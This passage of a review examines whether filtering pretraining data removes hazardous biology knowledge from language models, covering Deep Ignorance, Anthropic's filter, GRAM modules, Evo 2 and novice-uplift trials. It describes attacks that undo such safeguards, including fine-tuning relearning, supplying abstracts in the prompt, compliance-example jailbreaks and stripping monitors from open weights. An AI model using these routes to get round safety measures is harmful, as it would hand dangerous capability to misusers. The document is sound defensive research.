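The researchers identified 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, and scored the other 868 separately. Random guessing would have produced only about 20 such questions. The published scores imply that the three models would still get between 27% and 34% on the remaining 868 without seeing the questions, so the correction removes most of the shortcuts but perhaps not all.

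The researchers also tested models without showing them the options, and counted the answer with the lowest average loss per token as the model's choice. Since the model cannot compare the options, it cannot pick one for being the longest or the most carefully worded. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with the answer "both A and C".

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
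|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 biology questions | 53% | 41% | 40% |
| The 405 guessable questions | 73% | 57% | 49% |
| The other 868 questions | 43% | 34% | 35% |
| 1,076 questions without options shown | 36% | 27% | 24% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 45% | 45% | 43% |

Guessing gives 25% on every test in the table. On the 868 questions, both filters removed about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. When the options were hidden, they removed nearly all of its lead. The researchers suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice exams, which would explain the difference. The implied score of 34% without the questions supports this, since the filtered models did hardly any better with them. But the unfiltered model's lead was only 11 points when the options were hidden, so that test was also less able to detect any remaining knowledge.

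The filtered models might also have done badly because the filter had deleted too many exam-style documents. To check this, the researchers further trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both models' scores on the 868 questions rose by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

The shortcuts affect other models too. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% on all the biology questions, 65% on the subset of 868, and 46% without the answer options. Researchers who report only the full WMDP score may therefore mistake test-taking skill for hazardous knowledge, and a removal method can lower the score partly by disrupting that skill.

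#### Ordinary biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of ordinary biology with the high-school and college biology questions in MMLU. They included these questions in their measure of general performance, and describe the effect of filtering on that measure as minor. On the whole of MMLU, the weak filter made almost no difference and the strong filter lowered the score by less than two points.

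The biology score and the score for unrelated subjects both exclude virology and medical genetics, because these topics overlap with WMDP. This makes the comparison cleaner, but neither score measures how much ordinary virology the models lost. Virology was one of the areas RMU had damaged, and a filter that deletes documents containing two terms from virology papers probably harms it as well.

Deleting nearly a tenth of the training documents did little damage to most benchmarks. Because of this result, the team now considers deleting too little a more common problem than deleting too much, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the study.

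### Further training on the papers behind the test

O'Brien and colleagues tested how long the removal would last by fine-tuning the models on the 24,453 forget papers for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method similar to RMU that is applied after training. Circuit breaking trains small sets of added parameters to scramble the representations of forget text while preserving those of other text. Before the fine-tuning, circuit breaking lowered WMDP scores slightly more than filtering did when the answer options were visible, and slightly less when they were hidden.

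In the attack, a small amount of training brought the model with circuit breaking back to the unfiltered model's WMDP scores. This happened even when the training data was ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a user could undo the protection by accident. The filtered models improved when trained on the forget papers but stayed below the unfiltered baseline, and training on Wikipedia articles did not improve their scores.

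EleutherAI calls this resistance rather than robustness because the team does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data. The attack needs so little compute that a processor performing 400 trillion operations a second could finish it in about nine hours. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more.

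The researchers think that text may be a greater obstacle to an attacker than compute. Their attack used papers that experts had already selected, and building a truly hazardous collection might require rarer expertise. One experiment suggests that careful selection helps an attacker. The researchers fine-tuned models on 80,000 of the documents that their filter had removed, choosing those the classifier had scored as most relevant. For the same number of tokens, these documents raised WMDP scores less than the expert-selected papers did. But the WMDP questions were drawn from those same papers, so training on them may have taught the answers unusually directly. It is unknown how much effort an attacker would need to assemble equally effective text on a real hazard.

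The 305 million tokens equal 0.055% of pretraining, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's largest medical models matched the baseline's loss on medical papers after training on 0.010% or less. This does not show that filtering lasts longer for biology near the hazard than for medicine, because the studies differ in two ways. O'Brien and colleagues measured exam answers, and in Glarou and Jaggi's study the ability to answer questions recovered later than loss on papers. O'Brien and colleagues also report only one learning rate for the attack, whereas both medical studies searched for the rate that gave the fastest recovery.

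#### Training on false biology

The researchers also tried to strengthen the strong filter by teaching the model false information. They had a language model rewrite the forget papers in two versions, one with subtle errors and one with so many errors that parts of it made no sense, and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This seemed to slow relearning a little on the multiple-choice test, but it gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone and often raised WMDP scores. Even false text about biology may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit hints in the answer options. If so, this flaw in the proxy test hid any effect the false information had on the models' knowledge.

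### When the answer is in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if somebody provides it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of forget papers. They asked each model every question twice, once alone and once with the abstract that contained the answer.

The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Combining filtering with circuit breaking was a better defence, because circuit breaking disrupted the model's use of the abstract. But every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts.

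The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer given the abstract, so the test mostly measured reading comprehension. Background knowledge might matter much more in a complex project, where someone would also have to find the right documents, judge which ones to trust and combine them. The result is still a serious limitation when a model can search the web.

EleutherAI suggests that a company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness by training one filtered model and giving trusted users access to a database of the missing material. This would be far cheaper than training a separate model for them.

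#### Knowledge and willingness

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another group, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text. An attack that put examples of compliance with harmful requests in the prompt had a success score of 0.67 on the unfiltered model and 0.85 on the filtered one. Fine-tuning attacks worked about equally well on both.

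The researchers suggest that a model can learn to be rude or compliant from a few examples because this requires only a certain style of response. Detailed technical knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, and a few examples do not supply it. This fits the evidence so far, but the two models were small, and the researchers warn against assuming that the result extends to much larger ones.

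### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment in August 2025, the same month *Deep Ignorance* first appeared. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and pretrained models from scratch on the rest.

The researchers had no documents labelled as harmful or harmless, so they generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that did not refuse requests answered questions from WMDP to produce the harmful examples, and the ordinary version answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce the harmless ones. The researchers compared six ways of classifying documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written definition of harmful content, did best with an F1 of 0.96, but running it on the whole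 corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94.

Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the small model and tried having Claude 3.5 Sonnet recheck the documents it flagged. The model trained on the data filtered this way scored slightly higher on WMDP than the one trained without any filter, even though the second check should have made the filtering more accurate. The researchers suspect that real web documents differed too much from the synthetic ones on which they had compared the classifiers. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiments, classifiers with a higher F1 did produce better filters, possibly because the labelled examples came from real text.

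With the small classifier alone, filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Guessing gives 25%, so the share of the lead over guessing that remained was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67.

Anthropic therefore reports a reduction of 33%. If the margins are standard errors, the uncertainty on that figure is about five or six percentage points.

The team looked for side effects in prose, code, mathematics, MMLU overall, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. At the chosen filter strength, none of the scores fell significantly, although the mathematics results were noisy. Stronger filters mainly hurt performance in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the forget domain. The same pattern appeared in the medical experiments.

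The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so the experiment had little room to show a large effect. Anthropic describes the model only as "medium" in size and does not say what share of the corpus it removed. The reported score on WMDP questions also does not include O'Brien and colleagues' correction for guessing, so some of the margin above chance probably came from shortcuts.

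*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a post by the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, describes Anthropic's results as similar to his team's. On the full set of biology questions, his team's filters removed 42% and 46% of the lead over guessing, somewhat more than Anthropic's 33%. But the similarity is limited to scores immediately after pretraining, because Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune their filtered models on harmful text. They list this as future work.

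### Separate modules for four domains

Filtering produces one model for each choice of what to remove, so a company that wanted to serve virologists, security engineers and the general public with different models would need a separate pretraining run for each. Roland and colleagues tried to get all of these models from a single run with a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a block of hidden units that processes one token at a time. GRAM keeps this main block and places smaller blocks, or modules, beside it. In the 800-million-parameter models, there was one module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, with a tenth as many hidden units as the main block. The output of the layer is

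h(out) = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h(in)),

where E₁ is the main block, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and mᵢ is 1 for a block that is switched on and 0 for one that is off. The main block is always on.

When the model trains on a virology paper, the main block and the virology module both process it. Training always updates the module but updates the shared parameters on only half of the virology batches, chosen at random. On general text, training updates the shared parameters, and on a fifth of the batches it also switches on and updates a random module, so that the model keeps working well whether or not a module is present. After training, the developer switches off the modules that a particular user should not have, and the four modules allow 16 combinations.

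In SGTM, text with a forget label never updates the shared parameters. In GRAM it sometimes does, so those parameters can learn some virology directly. Updating them more often on this text makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but the model also retains more virology knowledge when the module is off.

#### Results with complete and incomplete labels

The researchers report the compute ratio, which is the share of its training that the baseline needed to reach the same loss as the model under test. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the finished baseline, and 0 would mean it has learned nothing about the domain.

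GRAM's ratios were close to filtering's, both on general text and on the domains, whether their modules were on or off. GRAM needed one training run to produce five versions of the model, while filtering needed five. LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, did about as well when the researchers trained one per domain on top of a model trained only on general text. But the adapters interfered with one another, and the model was worse at virology with all four on than with the virology adapter alone. GRAM's virology performance stayed the same with all four modules on.

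The researchers then hid the labels of half the training data. For filtering and the adapters, they treated the unlabelled text as general text, so unlabelled virology papers trained the shared model. Under GRAM, unlabelled text updated the main block and all the modules. The average compute ratio on removed domains was 0.60 with GRAM, which still leaves a good deal of ability, and 0.85 with either of the other methods. Shilov and colleagues had found a similar advantage for SGTM on Spanish stories, and this result extends that finding to scientific papers and code.

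To test durability, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from a removed domain, about half a million tokens. A post-hoc method that trains the model to give all tokens equal probability on forget text had greatly raised the loss on the removed domains, but the short fine-tuning reversed most of that increase. GRAM withstood the fine-tuning about as well as filtering did.

#### Comparing the four domains

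The headline figures average the domains, so they could look good because GRAM separated Lisp well, even if it separated virology poorly. Lisp may have been easier to separate because it has its own notation and the researchers removed it from the general code, so little of it should have reached the shared parameters by other routes. Virology shares its vocabulary with the biology in ordinary educational web pages, which stayed in the general data. Cybersecurity similarly overlaps with ordinary programming, and nuclear physics with the rest of physics.

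The researchers also repeated Lisp text more often than text from the other three domains, so a simple ranking of the four would reflect differences in training as well as differences between the subjects.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, always keeping virology and removing the other three domains. The compute ratio on the removed domains fell as models grew, for both filtering and GRAM, while performance on general text held up. The researchers think small models improve on specialised papers mostly by learning general language, which a filtered model also learns. In larger models, more of the improvement comes from learning the subject. Rathi and Radford found the same trend for medicine.

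The larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but the attack used half a million tokens for every model, which was a smaller share of the larger models' training. This result therefore does not show that an attacker with a proportionally larger budget would face more difficulty. The researchers did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes, and they attribute GRAM's unusually good virology result at 5 billion parameters to its settings.

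### Comparison with the medical experiments

Studies in medicine and the weapons-related domains found that removing a capability during pretraining lasted longer than removing it from a model that had already learned the subject. Their agreement is more convincing because they used different post-hoc methods and measures.

| Study | Forget domain | Largest model | Result of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
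| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion parameters | Token removal lasted 13 times as long as RMU |
| O’Brien and colleagues | Biology in WMDP | 6.9 billion parameters | Circuit breaking failed early, while filtered models stayed below the baseline |
| Roland and colleagues | Four technical domains | 0.8 billion parameters in this test | Half a million tokens mostly reversed post-hoc unlearning |
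| Chen and colleagues | Weapons information | Undisclosed | Not tested |

The studies also all found that a filter can remove much harmless text with little loss of performance on subjects far from the forget domain.

The sizes of the effects are much harder to compare. Rathi and Radford measured a compute slowdown of about 30 for document filtering. Roland and colleagues reported a compute ratio of 0.85 for filtering with half the labels missing and 0.60 for GRAM, which correspond to slowdowns of only about 1.2 and 1.7. This gap does not mean that virology or Lisp is harder to remove than medicine, because the experiments differed in other ways. Each of Roland and colleagues' four domains was only a tiny part of the training data, so their baseline had far less specialist knowledge to lose. Their filtered model was also still trained on half of the domain text. Finally, they calculated their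 ratio from the course of one training run, while Rathi and Radford compared models of different sizes.

WMDP scores cannot be converted into either measure. A model's accuracy above chance may fall by half because the model has lost half of its knowledge, or because it has lost the last facts it needed to choose between two plausible answers. O'Brien and colleagues did not train a series of smaller unfiltered models to show how much compute each score corresponds to.

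It is also unclear from the weapons-related studies whether token filtering would keep its advantage on material close to the hazard, because O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues removed whole documents, and Roland and colleagues labelled whole collections of papers and code. Token filtering might help more here than in medicine, because a paper about a useful vaccine may contain only a few sensitive passages. But it might do worse if a passage is sensitive because of how familiar words combine rather than because of any single token. Nobody has yet tested this on the WMDP biology questions with a baseline as strong as O'Brien and colleagues'.

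### What developers say about their own filters

O'Brien and colleagues list documents from 2025 in which Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic state that they filter harmful material from pretraining data. Some of these statements concern models whose weights anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4. EleutherAI also cites the model card for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model in August 2025.

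According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of these documents explains precisely what the company removed, how it did so, how much it removed or how it checked the result. Anthropic did describe classifiers and report a measured effect for its experiment, but the experiment used a research model and does not show which filter, if any, the company used for a released one.

EleutherAI attributes the silence to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Safety can also be a reason to withhold details. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but kept back the documents their filter had removed.

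Without such details, readers can learn little about what a model knows from a company's statement that it filtered the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter deleted 8.42% of the main pretraining documents, while another, which removed only documents its classifier judged more likely harmful than not, deleted 0.94%. A developer could describe either filter with the same sentence in a model card.

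## What a proxy result says about a real hazard

Suppose a developer reads that token filtering left a model unable to pass medical exams, and decides to use the same method on text about biological weapons. The reasoning behind that decision has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The method removed the proxy domain.
2. The proxy domain resembles the target hazard in whatever decides whether the method succeeds.
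3. So the method will remove the target hazard.

The experiments support the first premise, within the limits of what they measure. The second is an assumption that experimenters rarely state. It requires medicine to resemble weapons only in the features that matter for the removal method, but nobody has a complete list of those features. Plausible candidates are how common the text is, whether the capability consists of facts or skills, how closely it is tied to legitimate science, how large the model is, and how much more the labelling model knows than the model in training.

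A proxy can look fairly similar to the real hazard in every respect and still be a weak guide to it. If the conclusion required a match in all five respects, and each had an independent 80% chance of matching, the chance of a complete match would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 80% figure is invented, and a method may well work on the real hazard despite a mismatch.

### How common the text is

Rathi and Radford's classifier flagged 18% of their documents as medical. Text that would help someone build a weapon is presumably far rarer. This makes the developer's task easier in one way, because the model has fewer examples to learn from and the developer can delete all text related to the hazard and still have enough left for training. O'Brien and colleagues deleted more than 8% of their documents with little effect on general performance.

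Rare text is also harder to pick out. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 89% of hazardous tokens and 89% of harmless ones, as in the earlier medical example, and one token in a thousand is hazardous. The filter would produce these results for every million tokens:

| | Hazardous tokens | Harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 890 | 109,890 |
| Kept | 110 | 889,110 |

The classifier's precision is 0.8%, compared with about 57% when 14% of the tokens were medical. The developer discards 11% of the corpus to remove 890 of the 1,000 hazardous tokens in each million. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the remaining 110 per million add up to 1.1 billion. A real developer would look for a more accurate classifier, but its false positives would cluster in neighbouring sciences, where they do the most harm.

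One result suggests that how easily a domain can be filtered out depends less on its rarity than on how clearly it differs from other text. Marosi and Antal filtered astronomy, Rust and Chinese out of web text, where they made up 0.53%, 0.22% and 0.15% of the total. Their simple classifier looked only at the opening of each document. By adjusting only its threshold, they could reduce astronomy to 10% of its original amount, Rust to 3% and Chinese to 1%. Chinese was the rarest domain and the easiest to remove, probably because its characters are hard to mistake for anything else. Three domains are a small sample, but hazardous biology seems closer to astronomy than to Chinese in how clearly it differs from other text.

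The effect of filtering is harder to measure for a hazard that is rare in the training data, because the unfiltered model has less ability to lose. A filter that works equally well on medicine and on a rare hazard could therefore have a large measured effect on medicine and a small one on the hazard.

### Facts and skills

Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to recognise tokens related to medical knowledge, assuming that these are roughly the tokens that make a model better at medicine. They call this objective a proxy for what they want to remove. Their study therefore makes two substitutions, using medicine in place of a hazard and knowledge in place of capability.

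They consider the second substitution sound for medicine because models trained on the filtered text became much worse at it. To catch influential text that the classifier misses, they suggest data attribution, which covers methods that estimate how much each training example changed a model's behaviour.

We might expect the same success with a real hazard because dangerous projects also depend on particular facts. A model that has those facts wrong will give wrong instructions, however well it reasons. This argument is strongest for the parts of a project that resemble an exam, where someone needs a specific answer that appears in specialist text and can't easily be worked out.

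A proxy result is weaker evidence about hazards that depend on planning and troubleshooting. A model can learn how to narrow down why a procedure failed from software manuals, cookery forums and ordinary laboratory courses. A filter based on subject would keep this text because none of it is about weapons. Computer intrusion is an even harder case, because much of the skill is reading code carefully, which a model practises on every program in its corpus. If a developer removed articles about attacks, the model might no longer know the names of common techniques but still be able to find the flaws.

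### Entanglement with legitimate science

Medicine was a reasonable test of whether a filter can separate two related subjects, and the experiments found that filtering did some damage to biology knowledge but did not make it collapse. Hazardous biology may be more closely tied to related subjects. Anthropic warns in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which summarises the GRAM experiments on virology and other domains, that certain dual-use capabilities may overlap so much with ordinary knowledge that no technique could remove them without damaging that knowledge. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and says it is not sure it ever will.

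Entanglement causes collateral damage, and it may also let a model learn part of what the developer withheld from the science that remains in training. Marosi and Antal found that chess models learned much of how to answer a check without any training on such replies. They then also withheld training on positions where the king was not in check but a careless move would expose it. This reduced the rest of the corpus's estimated contribution to the skill by 63%, while withholding randomly chosen positions reduced it by 19% or 33%, depending on how many they withheld. The models had learned a large part of the skill from innocent but related material, which in biology would correspond to the science that a developer wants to keep.

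#### The dispute over precision

People who have worked on the problem disagree about whether a filter can spare legitimate biology. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company decided that filtering was not the right approach for chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on the models' abilities in these areas, and that broader filtering had mixed results. He thought more research might have helped, but that success would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. He considers classifiers that screen conversations easier to adapt to new attacks.

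A member of the *Deep Ignorance* team, speaking personally, welcomed the account but thought it left out too much to settle the question. It did not make clear whether Anthropic had used a simple list of terms or a filter with several stages, how much neighbouring knowledge the models had lost, whether the tests were exam questions or realistic tasks, or how far the conclusions came from experiments rather than extrapolation. The team member also stressed that the team had replaced the documents it deleted with extra text on general biology, which had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A developer who only deletes documents might therefore blame filtering for a loss that replacement text could have prevented.

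The limited published evidence favours the reply. O'Brien and colleagues brought a model close to chance on WMDP's biology questions with little loss on general exams, and Anthropic found no significant loss on standard benchmarks in its published experiment. But both tested models well below the frontier, mainly with multiple-choice questions. Jerry Wei was concerned with the much harder task of making a frontier model unhelpful to an attacker even when the model can search for information. A filter could do well on the published tests and still fail at that task, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic has not published the results behind Wei's account, so outsiders can't check how broad the filtering had to be.

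The disagreement also depends on who needs the knowledge. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher suggested that advanced dual-use biology might matter to only a small group of scientists. A developer could then train one filtered model for nearly everyone and continue training a copy on the withheld text for registered biologists. The public model might still be useful up to roughly the first year of a doctorate. The filter would be no more precise, but its errors would do less harm. This works for a company that controls access to its models, but someone who publishes the weights has to choose a single version for everybody.

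#### Filtered viruses in a model of DNA

Researchers have already tested the removal of a more hazardous domain in biological sequence models, which train on DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson applied a set of tests called BioRiskEval to Evo 2, an open seven-billion-parameter model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data.

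In one test, the researchers trained Evo 2 further on a small set of related viruses. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one processor, the model predicted the withheld kind of sequence about as well as harmless sequences of a type it had seen in pretraining. In another test, they left the parameters unchanged and fitted a linear probe to the model's internal representations. The probe predicted some effects of mutations about as well as a smaller protein model trained on unfiltered data.

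Wei and colleagues conclude that the filtered knowledge either returned easily or had never completely gone. The evidence that it returned easily is clearer. The evidence that it had never completely gone rests on a comparison with a model that differed from Evo 2 in size, design and training data, so equal scores do not establish that filtering had no effect. That would require a comparison with an unfiltered version of Evo 2. The recovered ability was also weak. Predicted and actual mutation effects had a correlation of about 0.2, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation, and the researchers call this far too low for reliable misuse. They could test predictions of disease severity only on influenza A.

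Language models will probably behave differently from biological sequence models. Related viruses have common ancestors, so a sequence that the developers withheld partly resembles many that they kept. A model that has learned how one family of sequences varies can therefore predict its missing members fairly well. Facts in text are often harder to infer from one another, and knowing the treatment for one disease may not help with another. A sequence model's performance is also easier to restore when it is measured by next-letter prediction, whereas a language model has to retrieve facts, apply them and explain them to help a user.

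The difference is one of degree, because biology papers also describe mechanisms that recur in many organisms, and a language model may use these to fill gaps in the same way. The Evo 2 result is therefore weak evidence about how quickly a filtered language model would recover, but it is a reason to include closely related harmless text in a relearning test as well as text from the forget domain.

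### Models much larger than those in the tests

The experiments suggest that capabilities should be easier to keep out of larger models, at least relative to unfiltered models of the same size. In the medical study, compute slowdown grew with model size, and the gap between having a GRAM module on and off widened up to five billion parameters. If these trends continued, a method that worked on a small model would work better on a frontier model.

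Rathi and Radford warn that the trend may reverse if a very capable model can learn from the few samples that the filter missed, or from a few examples that a search tool adds to its prompt. They call for tests on models with more than seven billion parameters, which is about the size of the largest filtered models in these experiments. Developers of frontier systems rarely disclose the size of their models, but those systems are far more capable than any model in the filtering studies, so applying the results to them requires a large extrapolation.

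In a small example from chess, the ability to infer a missing skill grew with model size. Marosi and Antal tested models on pairs of positions with the same two quiet moves, one legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. A model has to consider the whole position to choose correctly in both. Models trained only on games in which no check occurred chose correctly in 65% of pairs at 9.7 million parameters and 78% at 163 million. Models trained on all the games scored between 93% and 97%. The gap narrowed with size, though these models were tiny and chess follows a few strict rules. When the researchers used each game in at most one pair, the four models they tested scored between 57% and 72%.

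Search tools raise a different problem, because a model can use them to look up facts missing from its parameters. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use information in the prompt. Jerry Wei expects this to matter more as models do more of their own research. He said that Anthropic had also tried to filter what models find with tools, but that this did not provide enough assurance.

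Critics of filtering also argue that if a company must stop a model from finding and using dangerous information online, it needs safeguards that monitor what the model does. If those safeguards are good enough, they say, the company may no longer need to filter the pretraining data. Rathi and Radford reply in effect that filtering would make monitoring easier. A model that lacks the knowledge has to work through the problem at length in its chain of thought, the text it produces while reasoning, which would give a monitoring classifier much more to examine than a short question and answer.

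That reply helps only when a company runs the model. Someone who downloads the weights can remove the monitor and connect the model to any collection of documents. O'Brien, who helped to produce some of the best results in favour of filtering, considers filtering alone insufficient for models with downloadable weights and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to keep working as models become more capable.

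### A labeller that knows more than the model

The labels in the medical study came from systems far more capable than the models being trained. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label dangerous text.

This may matter less than it appears, because recognising a subject is easier than mastering it. A librarian can correctly shelve books on quantum field theory without being able to solve the equations. The final medical classifier was much smaller than the largest model whose data it filtered, and token classifiers trained on a weaker classifier's output outperformed that classifier. A company could use its previous model to label text for the next one. That would probably be good enough for a well-known weapon with an established vocabulary.

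The labeller is more likely to fail when the danger is not obvious from the subject. Two harmless-looking papers may become useful to an attacker only when someone combines their results, and a labeller that can't connect them will keep both. If the new model can connect them, the filter has missed the text it most needed to remove. Medicine hardly tests this, because a passage about a disease is usually recognisable as medical even to a reader who doesn't understand it.

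Rathi and Radford leave open how much computing power a labeller needs, relative to the model being trained, to label reliably. An experimenter could study this with medicine by keeping the main model fixed and using a series of weaker labellers, including some weaker than the main model. Rathi and Radford did something similar with classifiers, but all the labels originally came from much stronger systems. Methods such as SGTM may depend less on the labeller, since the model sorts some of the unlabelled text itself, but they still need enough correct labels to start.

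### Whether test scores track harm

Even if every available test indicated that a method had removed the hazardous capability, the developer could conclude that the danger had fallen only by assuming that lower scores mean people can accomplish less with the model's help. Exam questions measure the answers a model gives, but a person who wants to produce something in a laboratory must also understand those answers, notice when they are wrong and put them into practice.

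#### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this link with a randomised controlled trial. They assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The participants worked without guidance on five tasks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks ranged from measuring liquids accurately to growing cells, and together they resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

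The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four participants with language models completed it (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The difference was not significant (P = 0.759). The risk ratio, the first group's success rate divided by the second's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with language models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

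Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the 6.6% they observed in the internet group, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

Other results suggest some benefit. The group with language models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3% (P = 0.059). The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and that group had higher completion rates on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that language models would raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues did the pooled analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is less convincing than a planned test,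 but it probably rules out a very large effect of these language models on novices.

#### High scores and little success

The models in the trial did well on biology benchmarks. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a researcher's account of the trial from METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems. Someone who judged only by that score would have expected the novices to gain much more than they did.

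Language models did help novices a great deal when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

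The two studies used models from about the same period, and both compared novices with and without them. The people and tasks differed, so the laboratory setting may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is what one would expect if language models answer written questions well and novices have trouble turning the answers into physical work. Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants in both groups in their study named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits the idea that some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

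In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, analyzed the conversations from the trial. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of practical know-how was not the only barrier. They also report that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. They didn't run another laboratory trial, so their analysis doesn't show that novices would now succeed more often. But it is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as an estimate for current models.

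#### What the trials imply for filtering

These findings weaken the inference from test scores to harm. If access to a model did not help novices finish the work, removing the model's knowledge could not have made them less able to finish it. A filter might have halved a benchmark score without changing the results in the laboratory. Filtering also cannot lower the success rate below that of people working without a model, because a person with a filtered model can still use the rest of the internet.

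A filtered model, on the other hand, would ideally give wrong advice. If incorrect answers held the participants back in 2025, and newer models make fewer mistakes, then a model's knowledge may matter more to users now than it did in the trial. Removing that knowledge might then reduce their chances of success, even if lack of practical experience also remains a barrier. The reanalysis makes this more plausible, but benchmark scores don't show how large the effect would be.

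A direct test would compare people who use a filtered model with people who use an unfiltered one. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues did this. It would take a very large trial if success remained rare. Suppose that 6.6% of people with the unfiltered model finished and that filtering halved the figure to 3.3%. By the usual approximation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level would need

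n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.033 × 0.967) / 0.033² ≈ 670

people in each group. Hong and colleagues had about 76. Counting intermediate steps would require fewer people, and a harmless medical or laboratory task would avoid some of the risks, but the second solution brings back the question of whether the task is a good proxy.

The results for novices may also be weak evidence about experts, who can judge advice and supply missing skills. A trained biologist might get past the practical barriers that stopped the participants and benefit from a single fact that a novice couldn't use. For such a person, a benchmark of advanced knowledge could be a better measure of the danger.

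### Which findings are likely to carry over

The second premise is easier to defend when predicting which method will do best on a hazard than when predicting the size of its effect. The first prediction assumes only that the change of domain affects the competing methods in roughly the same way, while the second assumes that nothing important has changed. The judgements below are based on that difference and on how many domains researchers have tried.

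| Finding on proxy domains | Expected to hold for a hazard? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removal during pretraining outlasts the usual post-hoc methods | Probably | Researchers found it in several unrelated domains |
| The nearest retained domain suffers most | Probably | Labels are least certain there, and the subjects share content |
| Token filtering gives a better trade-off than document filtering | Uncertain | The evidence comes from medicine |
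| Filtering causes a particular compute slowdown | Doubtful | It changes with model size, the data and the filter |
| Relearning takes a particular number of tokens | Doubtful | It depends on the attack, the measure and the stopping point |
| A particular hazard is gone | No | Only tests of that hazard could support it |

#### Rankings of methods

The finding that pretraining methods rank above post-hoc unlearning has the best support. It appeared in medicine, Wikipedia biology, weapons-related biology and chess, with different models and measures. If a hazard were twice as hard to remove by every method, the numbers would change but the order would stay the same. A plausible reason for the order is that post-hoc methods have to undo what the model has already learned.

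Even this ranking can fail, as it did in some of Marosi and Antal's comparisons on subject–verb agreement. Future post-hoc methods may be better than the ones in these comparisons. The result is stronger evidence for preferring filtering to RMU than for a general rule about all methods.

A ranking of methods is less reliable when one method depends on a feature of the proxy. Token filtering, for example, may depend on words such as "catheter" that are medical almost wherever they appear. A developer would have to compare token and document filtering again on text that is dangerous because of how it combines ordinary words.

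#### Sizes of effect

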